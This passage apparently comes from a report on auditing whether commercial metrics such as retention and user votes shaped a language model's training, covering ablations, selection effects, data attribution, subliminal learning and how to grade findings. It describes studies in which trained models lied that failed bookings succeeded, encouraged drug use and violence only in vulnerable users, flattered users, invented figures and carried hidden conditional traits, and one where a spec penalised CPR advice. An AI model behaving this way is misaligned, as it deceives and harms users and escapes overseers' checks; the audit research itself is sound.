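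The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the versions that the majority had chosen. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. They instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source material. They then used GPT-4o to check texts about 1,024 new items per task for faults. The text feedback results for some of these faults appear below.

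| Task and fault | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with the fault before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: invented figures | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
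| Social media: invented figures | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In most comparisons, the model became slightly more persuasive and slightly less honest after training. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article it was given said 78. The clearest increase in dishonesty was in the Qwen model's social media posts, where the rate of invented figures nearly tripled. On the same task, however, the Llama model invented fewer figures after training.

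The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative change, since the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

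El and Zou's experiment is an incomplete ablation because it compares trained models only with untrained ones. Some of the change may therefore come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, whatever the audience preferred. Training another set of models on versions chosen at random would have separated the two causes. The paper reports averages over three runs, but these repeated the check for faults, not the training. Each training run took only one or two hours on a single chip, so other researchers could cheaply add the random control and repeat the training.

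El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, at least for that model and task, but the researchers did not ask whether the pitches had misled anyone.

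### Effects that an average can hide

An earlier experiment came closer to training on a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on the ratings of simulated users. When the tool for making bookings failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave it lower ratings for admitting the error. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved much worse after such training.

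In one version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

These results show how an ablation could miss the effect, but not how often real votes would cause it, because the researchers designed the situations to reward bad behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a model trained with votes encourages half of them to do something harmful. If a model trained without votes encourages nobody, the average rates differ by only one percentage point, which is within the chance variation in the OLMo 2 results. The auditor should therefore test separately with the kinds of users who are most likely to reward a bad answer.

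Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of making them. If a developer offers to retrain with filtered votes instead of without votes, the auditor should refuse, because filtering can change the form of an effect without removing it.

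### How much of the training to repeat

Retraining a model from raw text is rarely necessary, because commercial metrics mostly enter during post-training. The auditor can usually start from the last checkpoint that the metric could not have influenced. But if an earlier model trained on votes wrote some of the sample answers (route 6), the auditor also has to replace those answers. Otherwise both arms will learn the earlier model's patterns from them, and the difference between the arms will be smaller than the metric's actual effect.

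Repeating only post-training costs much less than repeating all of training, but is still expensive for an outsider. Han and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days to train a version of a 70-billion-parameter model. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Xiao and Aranguri assume, one run costs about $15,000 to $31,000, and six runs cost about $92,000 to $184,000. A large developer can easily afford this, although its newest models may need far more computation.

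A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain, but it may react differently to the same signal. In El and Zou's experiment, Qwen and Llama models of the same size moved in opposite directions on social media, so an auditor who had used Llama as a stand-in for Qwen would have got the direction of the effect wrong. A small model from the same developer, trained with the same data and rewards, is a better stand-in. It is most useful for deciding which possible routes of influence deserve a full-size test, because if only the small model were tested, the developer could still say that the large one behaves differently.

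### Supervising a run on the developer's machines

Outsiders can run the whole experiment themselves only if the developer has published its post-training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models that met these conditions. For a commercial model, the company's own engineers will normally have to run the training, and the company will usually hope that training with and without the metric gives similar results.

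It could help that along in ways that are hard to see. Engineers could raise the weight of another reward that also favours flattery, but only in the arm without votes. They could also repeat an inconvenient run and report the second result. An auditor can guard against this with a few rules:

- The company and the auditor sign a protocol that names the tests, the number of runs and the size of difference that would matter.
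- The auditor compares the two arms' code and configuration files line by line, and the only difference should be the removed signal.
- The auditor picks the random seeds after the company has sealed the code and data.
- The company hands over each finished model at once, and the auditor gives it a code name so that the scorers cannot tell which arm it belongs to.
- The final report includes every run, including those that crashed.

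The auditor also needs evidence that the declared runs took place, for example by replaying a few randomly chosen steps.

The protocol should also specify which checkpoint from each run to compare. Williams and colleagues tested the one with the highest user ratings, because a developer would probably choose that one in practice. In an ablation, this rule would use ratings to select a checkpoint from the run that is supposed to exclude them. Using the last checkpoint of every run avoids this problem.

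An old model may be impossible to retrain, for example because the company has deleted users' votes for privacy reasons or because its current software no longer runs the old code. The auditor can then ask the company to train a version of its next model without the metric alongside the release, while the data and code still exist. The result would apply to the new model and be only weak evidence about the old one.

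### When the metric only chose the winner

An ablation of the reward cannot detect a metric that the developer used only to choose among finished models (route 3). Suppose a developer trains ten candidates without any commercial metric and releases the one with the highest retention in an A/B test. The candidates differ a little by chance, and among them retention has a correlation of 0.5 with flattery. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, half of that carries over to flattery:

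0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations.

If the candidates flatter users 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the released model will on average do so about 21.5% of the time. It will flatter more than the average candidate in about 80% of releases, even though no reward contained the metric. This small effect can accumulate. If each new set of candidates varied around the last winner by the same amount, five releases would add nearly 8 points, as much as the thumbs-up reward added in the earlier example.

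Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for choosing the best of N answers, and the same mathematics applies to models. The expected change in any trait is

N × covariance(trait, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where U is a candidate's rank on the measure used for the choice, expressed as the share of possible candidates that score no higher. The formula does not assume a normal distribution. As N grows, only candidates near the top of the ranking matter, so a developer that tries 100 models can end up with a more extreme one than a developer that tries ten.

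The auditor can measure the effect by repeating the selection with the metric hidden. A panel of people who did not attend the original launch review receives the same ten candidates with all their quality and safety results, but no usage data. If the panel chooses the model that the developer released, retention probably made no difference to that release. If it chooses another, the auditor can compare how much the two models flatter users. This requires no retraining if the developer has kept the rejected candidates.

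The panel must not see close substitutes for the metric either. Meta's score for predicted hearts, for example, would have to be hidden from the panel because hearts are correlated with retention. For HH, the flattering GPT-4o candidate that OpenAI released in April 2025, the exercise would be worth doing twice. The first panel would see users' side-by-side preferences but not their return rates, so its choice would isolate the influence of return rates. The second would see neither, so its choice would show how much user data as a whole had influenced the release.

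One release is only one case, so the auditor should repeat the exercise for as many past releases as possible. Calculating the effect from the correlation between retention and flattery would be unreliable, because with only ten candidates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.9.

The exercise can also miss a metric's influence on the training recipe itself. Meta's engineers, for example, switched to a new training algorithm partly because it had raised engagement in a test. All ten candidates may share the effects of such a decision, so choosing among them again would not reveal those effects. The auditor would have to retrain with the alternative recipe.

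### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution is a cheaper substitute for an ablation. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, without training a new model for every example. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that its distinctive use is to explain what a model has learned, which is also what an auditor wants from it. The standard estimate is

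influence = −g · H⁻¹ · e.

g describes how the behaviour would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, and e describes how the model's error on the example would change. H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. An example scores high if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. H is enormous for a language model, so researchers either approximate it or leave it out and compare the directions of g and e.

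The way to check such scores is to remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) with OLMo 3 7B, which gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad career advice. They retrained the model 12 times for each set of removed examples. With the full data, it gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate, removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

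The scores therefore contained real information, but the behaviour largely persisted without the examples that had contributed most to it. A random 5% of the data produced the behaviour at about the same rate as the full set. Many of the examples evidently had the same effect, so the remaining ones could make up for those removed. Even if each of a million user votes has a tiny score, an auditor cannot conclude that removing all of them would have made no difference.

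Xiao and Aranguri obtained a larger effect with a different method on OLMo 2, which its developers had trained on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. For each pair, the researchers recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two answers. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the difference in activity between complying and refusing.

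Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour from 7.6% to 2.9%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking a language model to rate every pair. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, both of the more expensive methods worked better.

Removing whole sources produced the largest reduction. Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data, and four had contributed an unusually large share of the suspicious pairs. Without data from those four, the rate fell to 1.2%. An auditor could also treat user votes as a source. If votes supplied 10% of the preference pairs but 40% of those most closely linked to flattery, the auditor would have a good reason to pay for an ablation that removed all the vote data.

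It is unclear how accurate these methods are for the largest commercial models. Paulo and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Scores from another model also helped, but less, so an auditor who calculated them on a small stand-in would lose some accuracy. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed their ranking by retraining for one behaviour in one family of models, and they have not tested the method on reinforcement learning. When the reward in reinforcement learning includes a retention score, there is no fixed set of examples to trace. The auditor could still apply attribution to the reward model that produced the score and look for the user records that led it to score flattering answers higher.

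## What cannot be verified, and how to word a finding

An auditor who reads every record, tests the model and repeats the training may still have questions that no evidence will settle. Some arise from how a language model learns, and others from how people in a company make decisions. The auditor has to leave these questions open in the finding while still telling readers something definite.

### The missing design document

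Before programmers write ordinary software, someone decides what it should do. A bank's design might require a program to calculate interest daily and round it to the nearest cent. A reviewer can then check which part of the design each line of code implements. A line that moves the leftover fractions of a cent to a private account implements none of it, so the reviewer has good reason to ask who wrote it and why.

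A language model has no such lines. Its developer has documents about training, including reward configurations and the description of objectives that the EU's AI Act requires, but these show what training rewarded, not what the model learned. For example, nobody at Meta specified the "Bye! Sending Love!" that its model learned from the heart reward. An auditor who finds such a habit has no design to compare it with, and so can't call it a departure from one.

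A model specification fills part of the gap. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against such documents, using 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each developer's own model judged whether its answers complied. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Google's score is hard to interpret because it rests on rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

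A low score may also reflect the wording of the specification. OpenAI's specification told models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic safety advice. The judges therefore failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR might have saved the person's life.

OpenAI has since published its own measurements in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, so each clause gets fewer than three on average. The prompts are short, everyday conversations, so a model that became clingy only after an hour of emotional conversation could still score well. Another OpenAI model grades the answers. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by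 importance or by how often such situations occur.

Specifications also leave many cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on scenarios in which two values conflict. Where five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five broke the specification 4.6 times as often as in randomly chosen scenarios of the same kind. Many of these failures came from contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) described a similar gap in Anthropic's constitution as it then stood. The constitution left Claude to balance competing principles, so it did not specify what Claude should do when they conflicted.

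A bigger problem for an audit of commercial influence is that an answer can serve a commercial metric without breaking any rule. If someone asks for seven dinner recipes, one answer might give only the recipes, and another might give the same recipes and offer to plan next week's meals. Both comply with any reasonable specification, so the specification gives no reason to prefer either. A retention reward could favour the second answer in millions of conversations without causing a violation. Chan adds that developers are unlikely to publish a specification that discloses objectionable behaviour, so a model that follows its specification may still have been trained to do something the public would object to.

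### Whether return visits measure usefulness

OpenAI argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. An auditor who finds a retention score in a reward has to weigh this argument, which has considerable merit. People who get bad advice have a reason to switch to another chatbot, and switching is easy. A return visit may also come after the user has tried the recipe or run the code, so it can reflect results that the user didn't yet know when giving a thumbs up. OpenAI also distinguishes between frequent visits and long ones. In August 2025 it wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company that cared only about time spent would have little reason to do.

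Critics object that people often want things that are not good for them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better. The paper is mainly concerned with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where a comforting answer may do harm that appears only weeks later. Companies rarely observe these effects, so they train on signals that arrive sooner. This argument is about incentives and does not show that any particular developer rewarded retention.

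Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, provide some evidence about why people return. They interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries, focus groups and later interviews. Participants worried about dependence, privacy and one-sided validation, but some kept using the chatbots because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. Participants also described benefits, so their visits reflected both the product's value and the lack of anything better. The study shows that people may return to a product while doubting that it is good for them, but it cannot show how common this is, because the sample was small and consisted of people who already used chatbots this way every week.

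Return rates can mislead a developer even if satisfied users come back more often. Suppose that 50% of people return within a week if a chatbot solves their problem, and 30% return if it does not. Version A solves 80% of problems, so 46% of its users return. Version B solves only 70%, but its answers end with a teaser that raises the return rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, so 54% return. A developer that released the version with the higher return rate would choose the less useful one.

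OpenAI's argument therefore justifies monitoring return visits, but rewarding them is still different from rewarding usefulness. Outsiders usually can't tell from the model's behaviour which of the two was rewarded, because of the non-identifiability described earlier. The auditor should distinguish the fact from the company's interpretation, for example: "The reward included a prediction of return within seven days, which the company regards as a measure of helpfulness." If the company had agreed at the start that "helpful" excludes return visits, this reward would contradict a claim to optimise only for helpfulness. If it had insisted that "helpful" includes them, the reward would be consistent with the claim, but readers could see how little the claim ruled out.

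A developer could support its interpretation with later evidence. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a goal. If training on return visits raised the return rate but left people no more satisfied with their decisions a month later, the developer would have little basis for still calling the return rate a measure of usefulness for that model.

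### Choices that leave no record

Suppose an engineer must choose between two sets of training prompts that did equally well on every quality test. She knows the company wants more daily users, and she picks the set with more casual chat. She writes down only that both sets passed. The commercial aim has influenced training through route 4, but no document records that influence, and she may not remember the aim as her reason.

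*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that gaps and contradictions in specifications give annotators and training algorithms considerable discretion over which answers to rank higher. An annotator who has heard that the company likes lively answers can favour them in many small decisions without departing from any instruction.

An auditor could check whether a team tended to favour the more engaging option in close decisions, but a slight tendency is very hard to detect. If the team chose that option 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a team that did not care, the auditor would need nearly 200 independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Few developers will have documented that many comparable decisions. Even a clear pattern could have another explanation, such as a shared belief that livelier answers are better. An auditor can report at most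 that the recorded reasons were not commercial and that interviewees gave no commercial reasons.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Influence can also come from an earlier model (route 6), sometimes through text that shows no visible sign of the trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

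Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open ones. Nief and colleagues found it fragile in the open models they tested. The effect depended on the system prompt and on the size of the LoRA add-on they trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The untrained model named them 9% of the time.

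Later work shows that the effect does not depend on LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, which earlier results had suggested was unlikely. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the control group did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, 14% of students passed that test, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

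*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for this difference. It treats the trait as a direction in the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce because this helps it predict the teacher's outputs. Part of that direction is specific to the teacher's network, so reproducing it helps a different model less.

A preference for an animal is much simpler than a habit of holding attention, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complicated behaviour. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences the teacher had written. The student answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name, and never when it contained a male name. For this result, they trained the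 student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not only on the numbers it generated. They also cite two studies in which sycophancy passed from teacher to student.

As in the French example, a commercial habit could be conditional, appearing only when someone mentions cancelling a subscription, for instance. But these experiments used planted traits and carefully prepared data, not retention rewards and the varied data of commercial post-training, so they do not show how often a commercial habit would spread this way. The risk is probably highest when a developer trains a new version on answers from an older version built on the same base model. An auditor who reads those answers and finds no teasers or flattery cannot rule out inheritance. The finding should therefore name the earlier models whose training the auditor examined, and any unexamined models that supplied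 data.

### Changes after the audit

A finding about how a developer trained a particular checkpoint does not go out of date, because later events cannot change the training. But readers usually want to know about the chatbot they use, and the developer may replace the chatbot's model or system prompt the day after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or go back for review when one of them changes.

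For commercial metrics, those conditions should include the hash of the released weights, the version of the system prompt and the reward components the company uses. The auditor would have to check the training of any new checkpoint. A new system prompt would not affect the finding about training, but the auditor would have to repeat any behavioural tests that used the old one. Some changes bypass the company's normal process. Chan cites an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. He suggests that developers could eventually use signed statements from their hardware to let outsiders confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one.

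### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Developers sometimes object that it is unfair to ask them to prove that commercial metrics had no influence, because they cannot prove a negative. They are right about the broadest version of the claim, "No commercial metric influenced this model." It covers unspoken motives, inherited traits and every decision anyone made during training, and nobody could list all of these, let alone check them.

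An auditor can check a narrower negative claim if it concerns a complete and finite list. For example, the auditor can read the configurations for all 14 of a model's training runs, along with the definitions behind their reward components, and establish that no reward term used retention. The hard part is showing that the list is complete, so the auditor matches the declared runs to the computing cluster's job records.

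The developer also chose to make the negative claim, so the objection is a good reason to make narrower claims but doesn't excuse a broad one. If the developer said publicly that retention played no part in training, but can now support only a statement about reward terms, it should correct the public statement.

### Grades of finding

A finding should give a separate grade for each statement, route and period. An overall verdict such as "passed" would allow strong evidence about the reward to hide a complete lack of evidence about release decisions. The following grades cover most situations:

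| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | A genuine record, or testimony that other evidence confirms, shows something the company denied. | "The reward in run 87 included a prediction of return within seven days." |
| In doubt | The evidence points against the claim, but another explanation remains plausible. | "The reward model favours teasers. The company has not given us its training labels." |
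| Not determined | The auditor could not get the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. | "The company refused to provide launch minutes for three of five releases." |
| No evidence found within this scope | A limited test or review found no sign of influence. | "In tests on 4 May, closing hooks were no more common with ads than without. We could have detected a rise from 10% to 20%, but probably not to 13%." |
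| Supported for these routes and dates | The auditor examined a complete set of verified records. | "No reward term in the 14 runs behind this model used retention or a prediction of it." |

An outsider with only black-box access can report finding no evidence of commercial influence, but cannot support a claim about how the model was trained. The finding should state how small an effect the test could have detected.

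Financial auditing uses a similar distinction. In a review, an accountant mainly asks questions and compares figures, then gives limited assurance, worded negatively: nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts were materially wrong. In a full audit, the accountant tests the underlying evidence and states an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. This positive wording gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. "No evidence found within this scope" corresponds roughly to limited assurance, and "supported" to reasonable assurance about a much narrower subject.

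The comparison with financial auditing is limited because auditors judge accounts against established rules and decide which errors are large enough to matter, while no comparable standard exists for commercial influence on a model. A company might argue that a retention term with a tiny weight is immaterial, but a claim that the reward contained no such term would still be false.

Brundage and colleagues, a group led by the auditing institute AVERI, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. Their proposal concerns safety and security, but it counts addiction to AI as a risk, so an audit of engagement rewards would fit within it.

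| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main basis for the conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Evidence the auditor gathers directly, including samples of training logs, decision records and interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden runs; sophisticated fraud |
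| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

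In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They described the top two levels as not yet feasible, and called their cost estimates very uncertain.

The sample conclusion for AAL-1, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", has the same form as "no evidence found within this scope". A finding of "supported" requires at least AAL-2 access. It also requires the auditor to read every reward configuration, whereas AAL-2 relies on samples. The finding should state that the auditor assumed there was no elaborate fraud, because AAL-2 could not rule it out.

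If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, that is, to treat the refusal as evidence against the company. They compare this with existing standards for financial audits. But a financial auditor who can't get the evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not declare the accounts false. The same restraint makes sense here, so an unexplained refusal can justify a finding of "not determined", or "in doubt" if other evidence points the same way, but never "contradicted".

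### How far the evidence should change someone's mind

The grades describe the evidence without giving a probability that a commercial metric shaped training. Readers who want one can work it out with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × chance of this evidence if the metric shaped training / chance of it if the metric did not.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that retention shaped a model's training, and a behavioural test then finds no sign of it. Suppose also that the test would find nothing 60% of the time if retention had shaped training, because the effect might be small or appear only in unusual conversations. If retention had not shaped training, the test would find nothing 90% of the time rather than always, because flattery and teasers can have other causes. The odds that retention shaped training are now 0.6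 to 0.9, or 2 to 3, so the probability falls to 40%.

Next, the auditor examines a verified set of records and finds nothing commercial in them. Suppose this would happen 20% of the time if retention had shaped training, through an unrecorded choice for example, and 95% of the time if it had not. The odds become

(2/3) × (0.2/0.95) ≈ 0.14,

which is a probability of about 12%.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much verification matters. If nobody had checked that the records were complete, a company that used retention might still produce records showing no sign of it 70% of the time. The same documents would lower the probability only from 40% to 33%. The records are also much more informative than the test. Verified records alone would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 17%.

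The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are related only through whether retention shaped training. This may not hold, because a company that carefully trained away every visible teaser might be equally careful about what it wrote down. If a company that used retention and passed the test had clean records 40% of the time, instead of 20%, the final probability would be about 22%.

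Readers will also start with different estimates. With the original figures, someone who thought it 80% likely that retention had shaped training would end at about 36%, and someone who started at 20% would end at about 3%. An auditor who publishes only a final probability hides this difference. It is better to publish the estimated chances of each result, with the reasons for them, so that readers can apply them to their own starting estimates.
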